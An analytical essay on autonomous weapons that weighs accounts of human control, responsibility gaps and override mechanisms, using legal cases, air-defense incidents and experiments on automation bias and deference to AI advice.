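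Veluwenkamp and Hindriks test for a control gap by asking whether the agent exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk. A drunk driver does, so he has a control gap. A sober, careful driver who crashes because the sun is in her eyes has no control gap, however tragic the crash is. The same is true of a careful rifleman when a gust carries his shot wide. The soldier with the grenade has no control gap either, provided Wood is right that the risk to civilians was justified.

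The definition and the test give different results for people who misuse abilities they have, such as the blind shooter. If he fires over a town, the risk is unacceptable, so he has a control gap. But if he is sober and sane, he is able to respond to moral reasons but ignores them, so his ability doesn't fall short. This difference matters less for machines, which can't choose to ignore a reason they could have acted on. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks add that the acceptable risk may be lower for machines than for people, so a machine doesn't pass merely by making fewer mistakes than a human would.

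They describe four ways to close a machine's control gap:

- Engineers turn the machine into a moral agent, if that is possible.
- Designers give its operators meaningful human control, including the ability to intervene.
- Engineers add safety barriers that prevent accidents or limit the damage.
- Regulators or others restrict the conditions in which it operates, for instance by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

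Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that safety barriers and restrictions don't give anyone more control. They lower the risk, and so reduce how much control people need over the machine. Most of Wood's limits work this way. When the deployer of the anti-tank weapon waits until dark, the weapon can be expected to strike fewer bulldozers, but it is no better at recognizing them. Wood would call her decision an exercise of control, while Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would say that she has made less control necessary.

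The two views differ partly in wording, since both tell her to wait until dark. But on the second view, she could make a weapon safe enough to use without having to show that anyone controls it during the flight. This may be a more honest defense of a weapon off the loop, though it won't satisfy people who object to uncontrolled weapons for reasons other than risk.

### The responsibility gap

Critics of autonomous weapons also worry that if nobody controlled a strike, nobody can be responsible for it. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, illustrates this with a drone whose commander orders it to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets. The drone bombs a column of enemy soldiers who were trying to surrender. The argument for a "responsibility gap" then runs roughly as follows:

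1. A person is responsible for a result only if she had control over it.
2. The drone selected the column itself, so the commander had no control, or too little, over whether it bombed these soldiers.
3. Therefore, the commander isn't responsible for the bombing.
4. The drone isn't responsible either, because it isn't a moral agent.
5. There is no other plausible candidate.
6. Therefore, nobody is responsible, although a human pilot who had chosen to bomb the column would normally have been.

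In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias developed the argument as it applies to machines that learn. He thinks a person has enough control to be responsible only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary product passes this control to the user by specifying how the product will behave. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down his house is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

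Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting and loses a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since the sale. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine's behavior to take responsibility for it.

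This does little to weaken Wood's argument, because Wood excludes weapons that change their own rules in the field. A weapon with fixed software is closer to the candle, if its manufacturer has described its behavior accurately and its deployer has understood the description. Another of Matthias's examples is a bigger problem for Wood's argument. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and during a sandstorm the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias doesn't hold the technician responsible, because she had reduced control, and he thinks society bears the loss. But that judgment seems to depend on nobody having been hurt. If she had driven the vehicle toward a camp full of people, unable to see where it was going, few would excuse her because of the delay.

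Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007. Himmelreich quotes him as saying that having someone responsible is "a fundamental condition of fighting a just war". If so, a responsibility gap is a reason not to use autonomous weapons at all. Matthias, by contrast, thinks giving up learning machines is unrealistic. Sparrow concedes that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that it is hard to predict, then using it is like firing long-range artillery, and the officer who decides to fire remains responsible. So his argument works only if the weapon makes choices in some stronger sense, and Wood denies that any machine does.

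### The choice to deploy

Himmelreich accepts that responsibility requires control, and even that the weapon decides things in a thin sense. He argues instead that the commander did control something that matters. In his definition, a person controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give such that:

- if she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
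- if she didn't give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

The commander doesn't control whether the drone bombs this particular column, because in similar situations it would bomb another target or none. She does control the broader outcome that the drone flies and bombs either some target or none, because this happens only if she gives the order. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome. She therefore controls whether anyone is exposed to the risk of being bombed.

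Himmelreich compares her to a killer with two victims and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer doesn't control which victim dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. He is responsible partly because he controls whether one of them dies. Himmelreich also considers a commander of mountain rangers who orders a dangerous rescue in which the injured climber and one ranger die. She wanted the opposite result and may not deserve blame, but others can still ask her to justify the risk she took.

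The comparison with the killer makes Himmelreich's case look slightly stronger than it is. The killer's machine is certain to kill somebody, while the drone may return without dropping a bomb. "Some target or no target" covers everything that could happen after launch, so controlling that outcome is just controlling the launch. The blind shooter also has this kind of control, since somebody might get hurt if he fires and nobody will if he doesn't. Every deployer therefore has the kind of control Himmelreich describes, however little she knows about her weapon.

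This is enough for his purpose, which is to show that a lack of control doesn't excuse the commander, not that she has meaningful control over the strikes. He limits the claim to commanders with a real choice about whether to deploy, and says that control is at most part of what makes someone responsible. The person must also have been able to foresee the risk. He thinks the commander probably could, because everyone knows that weapons make mistakes and armed forces test them. Whether she is to blame depends on further facts, such as the evidence she had.

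He models his definition on regulative control, which includes the power to bring about a different outcome. The commander has that power until launch, since she can keep the drone on the ground. So even someone who thinks responsibility requires alternatives needn't conclude that it requires an override.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reject the responsibility gap more bluntly. They define it as a case where blame is fitting but nobody can be blamed, and argue that this is incoherent. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can only be a reason to do something if it is possible to do it. So whenever blame is fitting, someone can be blamed. This argument refutes the definition but does less to address the underlying worry. The families of the dead soldiers might say that something terrible happened and that it is bad if nobody has to answer for it, without claiming that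 blame would be fitting.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also reply, more practically, that critics give up the search for a responsible person too soon. Someone may be indirectly to blame for harm because of something he did earlier, as a drunk driver is because he drank. Designers, manufacturers and regulators may be to blame for releasing a machine with a control gap, even if it never hurts anyone. If it does, they are indirectly to blame for the harm as well. Sometimes nobody is to blame, because the harm was an accident. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that comparing the machine with an adult makes this possibility easy to miss, and that a young child is a better comparison, since we don't assume that someone must be to blame whenever a child does harm.

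### The gun in the farmhouse

In *Katko v. Briney*, Chief Justice Moore (1971) wrote for the Iowa Supreme Court on a much simpler unattended weapon, the spring gun, a firearm that an intruder sets off. The court considered whether Edward and Bertha Briney could use one to protect their empty, boarded-up farmhouse, which was several miles from where they lived. According to Petersen's summary of the case, after years of break-ins Mr. Briney pointed a shotgun at a bedroom door and rigged it to fire when the door opened. He first aimed it to hit an intruder in the stomach, then lowered it to the legs at his wife's suggestion. Nobody could see the gun from outside the room, and he put up no warning about it.

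Marvin Katko broke in, and the gun seriously injured him. According to Legal Dictionary's *Katko v. Briney*, he won $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the verdict. StudyBuddy Pro's *Katko v. Briney* quotes Mr. Briney as admitting that he set the trap because he was "mad and tired of being tormented", but he said that he didn't intend to injure anyone.

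The Brineys weren't watching the gun, and once the door began to open nobody could stop the gun from firing, but they still had to answer for the shot. They had chosen the weapon, the room and the trigger, and had limited the harm by lowering the barrel. Wood expects a deployer to make the same kinds of choices. On his view, the Brineys controlled the gun, and it did what they had set it to do.

Sparrow could fairly reply that the spring gun case doesn't affect his argument, because a spring gun doesn't identify targets. The case shows only that an owner's absence doesn't remove responsibility, and it concerns legal liability, which can differ from moral responsibility. Still, *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) looks to the case for lessons about robots that guard property.

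The Brineys' control over the gun didn't make their use of it lawful. LexPlug's *Katko v. Briney Case Brief* gives the rule that owners may not use force likely to kill or seriously injure a trespasser just to protect property. They may use it only if the intrusion threatens the occupants with death or serious harm, and this house had no occupants. The same rule would have applied if Mr. Briney had waited behind the door with the shotgun. He could have looked at Katko before deciding whether to shoot, but he still would have had no right to shoot him for stealing.

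## What the power to override adds

If Mr. Briney had waited behind the farmhouse door himself, he could have chosen not to shoot a lost child or a neighbor who had smelled smoke. His spring gun would have shot either of them, because it was set to fire at whoever opened the door, no matter how low he aimed it or how well he knew its mechanism.

The best case for an override is that important news can arrive after the settings are fixed, as with the sick colleague's phone call. A deployer can program a weapon to hold fire when it recognizes a red cross, but she can't anticipate everything. Two hours after launch, a doctor might phone to say that he has moved forty patients into a shed beside the radar. Only a person who can still stop or redirect the weapon can act on that call.

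An officer needs both an abort button and up-to-date information about the valley, because neither helps without the other. She doesn't have to watch the weapon to get that information, and she may learn more from a phone call than from the weapon's camera.

An override can also cover only part of a mission. Wood says deployers can alter a weapon's parameters until they deploy it or until it reaches a point of "no return". For example, a weapon might circle for two hours within radio range and then fly the last ten minutes out of contact. Only news that arrived during those ten minutes would come too late for the operators to act on.

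### The duty to suspend an attack

International law already obliges attackers to respond to some such news. Under Article 57(2)(b) of the first Additional Protocol, they must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organization that publishes guidance on the law of war, explains that the parties can't rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground. The doctor's call could well trigger this duty. A ceasefire is less clear. An enemy radar is still a military target after the shooting stops, but destroying it may no longer bring an advantage that could justify harming anyone.

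On a permissive reading, the duty to cancel or suspend an attack binds deployers only while they can still act. The ICRC's study of customary law words it as a duty to do everything *feasible*. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, and it would be strange to conclude that every gunner breaks the law. Some lawyers go further and deny that the rules on precautions require human judgment when a weapon selects and engages a target. On their view, a program could carry out the required suspension by breaking off an attack when its sensors detect a protected object.

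A stricter reading responds to the worry that an attacker could escape the duty by choosing a weapon she can't suspend. The law would hardly excuse a commander who turned off her radio so that nobody could tell her about a school near the target, even though the school never became apparent to her. Article 57 also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions when they choose their weapons and methods, so an attacker who had an equally effective weapon with a working radio link arguably should have used it.

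Both readings seem right about their own examples. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, which leaves little time for anything to become apparent, whereas a weapon that searches for three days leaves plenty. The most defensible position is probably that Article 57(2)(b) doesn't by itself ban weapons that nobody can recall, but that a deployer who gives up the ability to suspend an attack has to weigh that loss when she decides whether to launch. The duty to suspend an attack still applies to whatever she can stop. If she has launched forty of her fifty Harpies when the news arrives, she has to keep the other ten on the ground.

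Armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, but generally where there are no civilians, and often under human supervision, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The ICRC warns that the constraints on where they use these weapons, and against which targets, are loosening.

### When an override is worth having

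An override has costs as well as benefits, and a simple test compares them. It uses six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that circumstances turn, so that the device should no longer do what its deployer set it to do.
- *d* is the chance that somebody notices this and acts in time.
- *L* is the harm that a successful override averts.
- *f* is the chance that somebody overrides the device by mistake.
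- *C* is the cost of a mistaken override.
- *k* is the cost of the link, including its price and weight and the risk that an enemy will detect the signal or take it over.

An override is worth having when:

*p × d × L > f × C + k*

People easily forget *C*, because stopping a weapon sounds safe. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) describes a case from May 1987 in which the captain of the frigate USS Stark decided not to engage an Iraqi jet that the ship had observed for an hour. The jet hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. An operator who wrongly aborts an interception takes the same risk as the captain, although he was holding fire rather than stopping a machine.

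The following values are invented to illustrate the test. Suppose there is a 1% chance each hour that circumstances change. The chance that nothing has changed is then 99% after one hour and 0.99⁷², or 48.5%, after 72 hours, so *p* rises from 1% to 51.5%. Suppose also that *L* is 100, *d* is 0.5, *f* is 0.02, *C* is 20 and *k* is 1. For a one-hour flight, the benefit is 0.01 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.5, which is less than the 0.02 × 20 + 1 = 1.4 needed to justify the override. For a 72-hour flight, the benefit is about 25.8, well above 1.4, so the override passes the test.

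| Length of flight | *p* | Benefit | Cost if *f* stays at 2% | Cost if *f* is 2% in each hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1% | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 hours | 3% | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 24 hours | 21.4% | 10.7 | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| 72 hours | 51.5% | 25.8 | 1.4 | 16.3 |

The last column is included because a link that stays open for three days gives people more chances to press the wrong button. The override becomes worth having after just under three hours if the chance of a mistake is 2% for the whole flight, and after about nine hours if it is 2% per hour. In both cases, an override becomes more valuable as the flight gets longer, and a deployer who can't have one can keep the flight short instead.

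The test adds up harms to different people, which limits how a commander may use it. *L* may be civilian deaths and *C* a failed mission, and the law doesn't let her weigh one against the other however she likes. If an override narrowly fails the test but would be easy to provide, she should probably provide it anyway.

The test also doesn't show whether a deployer without an override is in control. But on long flights, the value of an override starts to matter for control. Wood requires a deployer to know her weapon well enough to reasonably foresee its outcomes. If the situation she planned for has an even chance of changing by the end of the third day, she can't foresee much about what the weapon will do then, unless her limits would also keep it harmless after the change. By Wood's standard, she needs a shorter flight, tighter limits or an override.

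### Airbags and mines

An airbag fails the test because *d* is close to zero. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), by a former US Navy fighter pilot turned robotics professor, puts the delay between seeing a problem and acting on it at about half a second, even for someone paying perfect attention. An airbag has to inflate much faster than that. Inflating into a child leaning on the dashboard would be terrible, but nobody could press an abort button quickly enough to prevent it. The button could only do harm, for instance if a driver pressed it in panic just before a crash. Many cars instead have a switch that turns off the passenger's airbag before the journey, so that a parent can put a baby seat in that seat.

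Mines are the opposite case because *p* keeps growing for years. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that people start using the land around a mine again. The chance is 11% after a year and 70% after ten years. With the earlier values for *L* and *d*, an override that still worked after ten years would bring a benefit of 35. But an ordinary mine has no receiver, and a radio link that works underground for ten years would be expensive. A clearance team can intervene by removing the mine, but this is slow and dangerous. It is usually cheaper to lower *p* by building a mine that stops working after a month.

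States largely chose this cheaper solution in Amended Protocol II, a 1996 agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It covers, among other things, antipersonnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. No more than 10% of these may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup feature that makes it inoperable, for example when its battery runs out. With both features, no more than one mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 of them, up to 1,000 may fail to destroy themselves in the first month, but no more than 10 should still work after four months. (States that have joined the Mine Ban Treaty can't use these mines at all.)

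Antipersonnel mines laid by hand don't need these features if they are in a marked area monitored by soldiers, with a fence or something similar to keep civilians out. The soldiers can't stop a mine once somebody steps on it, so the protocol requires a kind of contemporaneous oversight here, but no override.

The rules for anti-vehicle mines are looser. Scattered ones need a self-destruction or similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible", and hand-laid ones don't need one at all, although the parties have to deal with their minefields without delay once active hostilities end. Wood mentions planting anti-tank mines as a clearly acceptable use of a weapon that nobody controls directly, but a hand-laid mine that lasts for decades is a poor example. Even if its deployer chose the road and the trigger weight with great care, a school bus may be using that road ten years later.

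### Did the mine-layer cease to control the mine?

Hague Convention VIII of 1907, one of the precedents that Human Rights Watch cites, seems to contradict Wood directly. It requires a drifting contact mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it "ceases to control" it. Yet that person chose the mine, the place and the moment, as Wood would have a deployer do.

This is slight evidence against Wood's view of what "control" means, since the drafters evidently meant a kind of control that ends when the layer releases the mine or soon afterwards. But Wood sometimes uses the word this way too. He says that deployed weapons can be "utterly outside of human control" and argues that their deployers still control them, which is consistent only if he uses "control" in different senses. He would agree with the convention that the layer has no immediate control over a drifting mine.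 The convention leaves open whether the layer controls it in a broader sense, through his earlier choices.

The convention's treatment of anchored mines fits Wood's account better. They don't have to become harmless after an hour, but they must as soon as they break loose from their moorings. An anchored contact mine is no easier to call off than a drifting one, but it stays where its layer put it, so his choice of place continues to limit what it can hit. That limit fails when the cable snaps, which is when the mine has to become harmless. The drafters were therefore more concerned with whether limits set beforehand still held than with whether anyone could intervene.

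### Six seconds to decide

The power to override helps only if a supervisor notices a problem in time to act. Bode and Watts studied air defense, where armed forces have used automatic functions for decades. They catalogued 28 systems and examined several incidents in which such systems shot down the wrong aircraft. Several of the guns and missiles that protect a ship or a base at close range reportedly take only about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. A supervisor who needs half a second to react has little time left to check whether the machine is wrong. Bode and Watts conclude that human control over specific targeting decisions has in some situations become meaningless.

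During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew, in two of the system's eleven engagements. The Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the aircraft didn't respond to the signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The US Army had become so confident in the system's automatic mode that it had cut its crews' training and experience, and the officer who made the decision was 22 and had just finished training. The Army knew that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft but hadn't explained the problem to the operators.

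Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a ballistic missile defense system uses lethal force. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot missile system for many years, says that in practice this may mean little more than having "a warm body" at the console.

More time doesn't always help. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner four minutes after it first appeared on the ship's radar, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy jet landing on a carrier. The captain didn't know about the change. His crew told him that the aircraft was descending, although the system showed it climbing, and nobody senior checked.

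Crews with little information shot down two other airliners. In 2014 a Buk missile crew shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. The launcher was apparently operating without the radar and command vehicles that normally support it. In 2020 an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176. The operator had about ten seconds to decide, and tried but failed to reach his superiors for authorization.

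None of these incidents cleanly tests an override. The Vincennes crew decided to fire, and according to the British account of the Tornado incident, so did the Patriot crew. Bode and Watts think the Iranian system was probably in manual mode, and nobody knows what mode the Buk was in. So the people involved were mostly in the loop, and they still fired at the wrong aircraft. Someone who has to interrupt a machine within a few seconds will probably do even worse.

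Bode and Watts chose incidents that ended in disaster. When an operator stops a wrongful shot, there is no wreckage to investigate, so we can't use their incidents to estimate how often overrides succeed. The frigate USS Sides was nearby when the Vincennes fired and had the same radar data. Its captain didn't authorize a missile, because the airliner hadn't behaved like a combat aircraft.

Bode and Watts would keep the operator's power to abort, but they also want operators to understand how the system selects targets, know what is going on around them and be able to question the system's output. They consider this kind of control at the moment of use decisive, and more important than decisions made during development. That is a reasonable demand for weapons that leave people time to think, but training can't give operators more time when they have only six seconds.

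These fast guns fire by themselves only after somebody has switched them to automatic mode. An officer who expects friendly helicopters at noon can switch a gun out of that mode at half past eleven. She can therefore usefully override the gun, even though she can't override any single shot.

Requiring more human approval can also make a weapon useless. After the incidents in Iraq, the US military required Patriot crews to get specific authorization from an Air Force authority before engaging. Hawley says this took the Patriot "out of the fight" because ballistic missiles leave too little time to get authorization.

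### Hours of watching

A slower weapon gives its supervisor time to act, but she may not be paying attention when she needs to. Bode and Watts explain that automation leaves operators with either too much to do or too little. Those with too little find it hard to stay alert, and researchers identified a lack of vigilance as a key factor in the Patriot incidents. Operators who only monitor a system may also lose the understanding of how it works that they need to catch its mistakes.

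Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, which summarizes a series of articles on developers, commanders and operators, reaches a similar conclusion. Operators get tired and overloaded, and their attention drifts during long periods of monitoring. If the interface also hides uncertainty or limits the override, intervention becomes "more symbolic than substantive". Limits a commander sets beforehand can have more effect than a last-minute intervention. But Just Security still considers operators essential as the final safeguard, because they can stop an engagement that is about to become unlawful.

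The article gives no figures for how fast attention fades, but the test shows how much fading would matter. For the 72-hour flight, if the chance of a mistaken override stays at 2%, a supervisor has to succeed only about 3% of the time for the override to be worth having. If the chance is 2% in every hour, she has to succeed about 32% of the time. So even a sleepy supervisor can be worth having, but the more often she interferes by mistake, the more reliably she has to catch real problems.

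The problem is worse if the pilot can only watch. Some weapons send camera images until impact, which gives the pilot a short time to redirect them if the target turns out to be wrong. The former pilot in Technology and Society doubts that this gives much control, because stress and time pressure affect a pilot's judgment in those moments. On this view, the most meaningful control over an offensive weapon is deciding beforehand which targets to attack and under what conditions.

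But planners make mistakes too. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away, but the CIA had provided the wrong coordinates, and the reviewers failed to notice. Anyone watching the bomb would have seen it heading for the ordered coordinates, so an override could have saved the journalists only if someone who knew where the embassy was had been able to use it.

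It may therefore be better to give the override to people who are likely to receive important news than to someone who watches a screen. A duty officer who takes calls from hospitals and neighboring units could do the job without monitoring the weapon for three days, as long as she answers the phone, knows which weapons are in the air and can stop them.

### The freedom to hold fire

The arguments so far treat an override as a way of correcting mistakes. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, offer a reason for human control that would apply even if machines made no mistakes. They accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may be more precise than people and better at following the law, but they object that such weapons would systematically use all the force the law allows.

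The law of war permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but doesn't oblige them to. A sniper who sees an enemy soldier writing a letter beside his tent may usually shoot him, but she may also hold her fire because she doesn't want to kill him. Shany and Shereshevsky consider this freedom to refrain fundamental to human dignity and to keeping warfare humane. They argue that it supports a legal requirement of meaningful human control, which they base more on human rights law than on general principles of the law of war.

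A deployer can refrain too, by not launching the weapon. She can also build in some restraint, for instance by programming it to ignore vehicles that are driving away. But she can't take pity on a person she has never seen. One deployer with a thousand weapons also replaces a thousand soldiers, any of whom might have shown mercy or refused an order. A tired operator with a few seconds to veto an attack is a poor substitute for those soldiers, so the argument seems to support having a person decide on each attack, not merely having an override.

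Human involvement has drawbacks, especially if machines are more accurate. In 1994, American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two U.S. Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. The pilots were free to hold fire, but they believed they had no reason to. Anyone who wants to preserve the chance of mercy has to weigh it against the risk of mistakes like this one and of vengeance.

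Wood could accept all of this and still maintain that the deployer controls her weapon. The freedom to show mercy is a reason to involve a person, but it isn't a condition of control. A gunner can't spare anyone after firing a shell, yet we don't usually conclude that he had no control over the gun. If "meaningful human control" just means whatever human role a permissible use requires, Shany and Shereshevsky may be right to include the freedom to refrain. Their claim would then be that using the weapon without that freedom is wrong, which can be true even if the weapon does exactly what its deployer wants. Their argument is most persuasive for weapons aimed at people. It gives no reason to slow down a gun that shoots at incoming missiles, since they carry no people.

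## Carrying out a decision and handing it over

The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 could have held fire, but they had learned to trust the system. Wood worries more about people in that position than about someone who deploys a weapon she can't recall. He thinks someone can approve every strike without controlling any of them, because control depends on who made the decision, not on who was present when the weapon fired.

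### Extending the will and offloading it

Wood calls a system will-extending if a person uses it to carry out a decision they have made, and will-offloading if the person defers to it for the decision itself. In a note, he calls his account of the distinction "only a brief first look" and leaves a fuller one for later work.

In Wood's main example of will-extending use, a soldier wants to destroy every armored vehicle in grid square D-14 and sends a weapon that can do this. Nobody supervises the weapon or can override it. Wood holds that each of its strikes on an armored vehicle results from the soldier's decision.

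For Wood, launching a weapon isn't enough to control it. The soldier must also be competent, meaning that she can reasonably foresee the weapon's results and narrow them. If she decides to attack armored vehicles without this competence, her weapon may carry out a rather different attack.

Wood's main example of will-offloading is the decision support system, software that recommends a course of action for a person to accept or reject. Armed forces use such systems to find targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) explain in *What is Human in Judgment?* that American units with the Maven Smart System needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had relied on more than two thousand. US Central Command has reportedly used Maven extensively in the war against Iran, where senior commanders get information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

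Suppose an analyst using such a system approves each target it recommends, so that she is in the loop every time. If she approves a target only because the program recommended it, Wood thinks she has stopped acting as an agent, and he compares people like her to "meat-robots pressing buttons". It matters to him that the soldier thinks about D-14 before the weapon does anything, while the analyst starts thinking after she has seen the program's recommendation, which is likely to affect how she sees everything else.

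This reverses a common view of which use is safer. In *Human-controllable AI* (2025), Liu and Xu propose letting AI decide alone in routine, low-risk tasks. In high-risk tasks, which they say include autonomous weapons, they want AI only to support a human who makes the final decision, and they require that human choices really shape the outcome. The analyst who approves everything makes the final decision but doesn't meet the second requirement. Liu and Xu could therefore accept much of what Wood says about her without accepting what he says about the soldier.

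Wood's two ideas conflict when a competent user defers to the machine. He says that a system is under meaningful human control as long as its user meets the competence condition. If the analyst had helped to build the targeting program, she could predict its recommendations very well and would know which settings would narrow them, but she might still approve all of them unread late in a long shift. She would meet the competence condition, yet Wood also says that people who defer in this way control nothing. He needs a second condition, that the person has made the decision that the machine carries out. The soldier in his example meets both conditions, which is probably why he doesn't separate them.

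### How often people defer

Wood bases his worry partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. Experiments published in 2026 confirm that people have this tendency, but its strength varies widely between tasks.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI program or a human analyst then usually gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The non-cadets followed wrong AI advice in 9% of the analyzed trials, and the cadets made this mistake less often. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct AI advice, which is called algorithm aversion.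 Kahn and colleagues count the crew of the USS Vincennes as an example, because the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian.

The researchers think military education may explain the cadets' better results, though they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft, so they needed advice less. In practice rounds, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public and about 50% expected from guessing.

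*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in AI-assisted pathology, found automation bias at a similar rate. In about 7% of cases, people accepted wrong advice and made errors they would have been unlikely to make alone. They still performed better overall with AI than without it. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, though there may have been too few to tell. It did seem to make them more serious.

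*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people deferred far more. The researchers asked 123 students hard questions about physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. The students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, OpenAI's language model, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, and learned the correct answer after each conversation. Depending on the student, the model argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer to a question the student had felt unsure about.

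Students whose model had been right four times switched to its answer 95% of the time. When that answer was false, 96% accepted it, though this figure comes from only 24 conversations. Even students whose model had been wrong four times in a row switched 61% of the time, compared with the roughly 40% that Jones and colleagues estimated would have switched by chance.

Comparing these percentages directly would be misleading because they measure slightly different things. But one plausible reason for the large difference is that the students were less able to check the advice. In the trials that Kahn and colleagues used to measure automation bias, participants could look at the aircraft again. The students mostly couldn't check an argument about probability, since they had answered only 49% of the original questions correctly. If this is the reason, an analyst who looks at a clear photograph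 of a tank may reject a bad recommendation fairly often, while one who sees only a score that the program calculated from thousands of phone records has little evidence for rejecting it.

The students also had good reason to trust a model that had just been right four times. Their mistake on the fifth question looks like automation bias in the results, but calling it irrational would be harsh.

### What makes people defer less

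Feedback helped a good deal. In their summary of four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people who learned the right answers followed a consistently helpful model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without feedback, people followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, so they had not learned to tell the two apart. Analysts who select targets may get little such feedback. A destroyed building doesn't show whether the person inside was a fighter, and nobody may ever investigate.

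The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels they believed an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if correcting it took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favorably. A targeting program that requires one click to approve a target but a written explanation to reject it would therefore probably increase deference, even if its designers only wanted better records.

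Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve many requests in a row stop paying attention to them. They recommend deliberate points of friction, training people to recognize fatigue, and rotating staff. They also note that people agree with an AI system more often if they see its answer before forming their own. This supports Wood's point about the order of events and suggests asking the analyst for her own judgment first. Kahn and colleagues did this in their experiment, so their results may understate how much people defer when they see the machine's answer first.

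People can also adjust how much they defer. Kahn and colleagues told participants that their adviser had either completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it. Cadets changed their answers after 8.5% of recommendations from advisers described as well tested and 4.6% of those from advisers still in testing. The public barely distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets' caution seems sensible, although in this experiment the advisers described as well tested were no more accurate than the others. Relying on a description of a system's testing therefore protects people only to the extent that the description is true.

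### When deferring is reasonable

Some deference must be compatible with control. Wood himself mentions that GPS freed bomber crews from having to find targets with maps and compasses. A crew that trusts GPS defers to a machine about its location, but nobody thinks the crew has stopped deciding what to bomb. Wood also cites Fritz (2024), who defends deferring to highly reliable decision support systems. In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2024) suggests comparing opaque AI with highly trained human experts rather than with ordinary reasoners. We often follow an expert's judgment without being able to reconstruct the reasoning behind it.

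The case for deferring to a program can be strong. Suppose a program identifies targets correctly 95% of the time and an analyst working alone does so 85% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree in about 185 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the program will be right in 77% of those. Over the 1,000 cases, the analyst would make 150 mistakes if she always insisted on her own view and 50 if she always deferred.

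But if she always defers, she catches none of the program's 50 mistakes, even though her own judgment would have been right in about 42 of them. To prevent those, she has to know which disagreements she is right about, and that takes evidence the program doesn't have, such as a phone call from a village. When she has such evidence, she shouldn't assume the program is probably right, as she would in an ordinary disagreement.

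Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. As a program gets better, deferring to it becomes more reasonable, and the analyst becomes less likely to notice when she shouldn't.

An analyst who has examined the program's record, learned which cases it gets wrong and decided to follow it in all the others has made a decision that the program then carries out. Wood therefore goes too far when he says that a human who simply defers to a machine stops acting as an agent. A colleague who follows the same recommendations just to finish sooner might approve the same targets on a given day. But if the program gave a recommendation outside the range the analyst had checked, she would stop and the colleague wouldn't.

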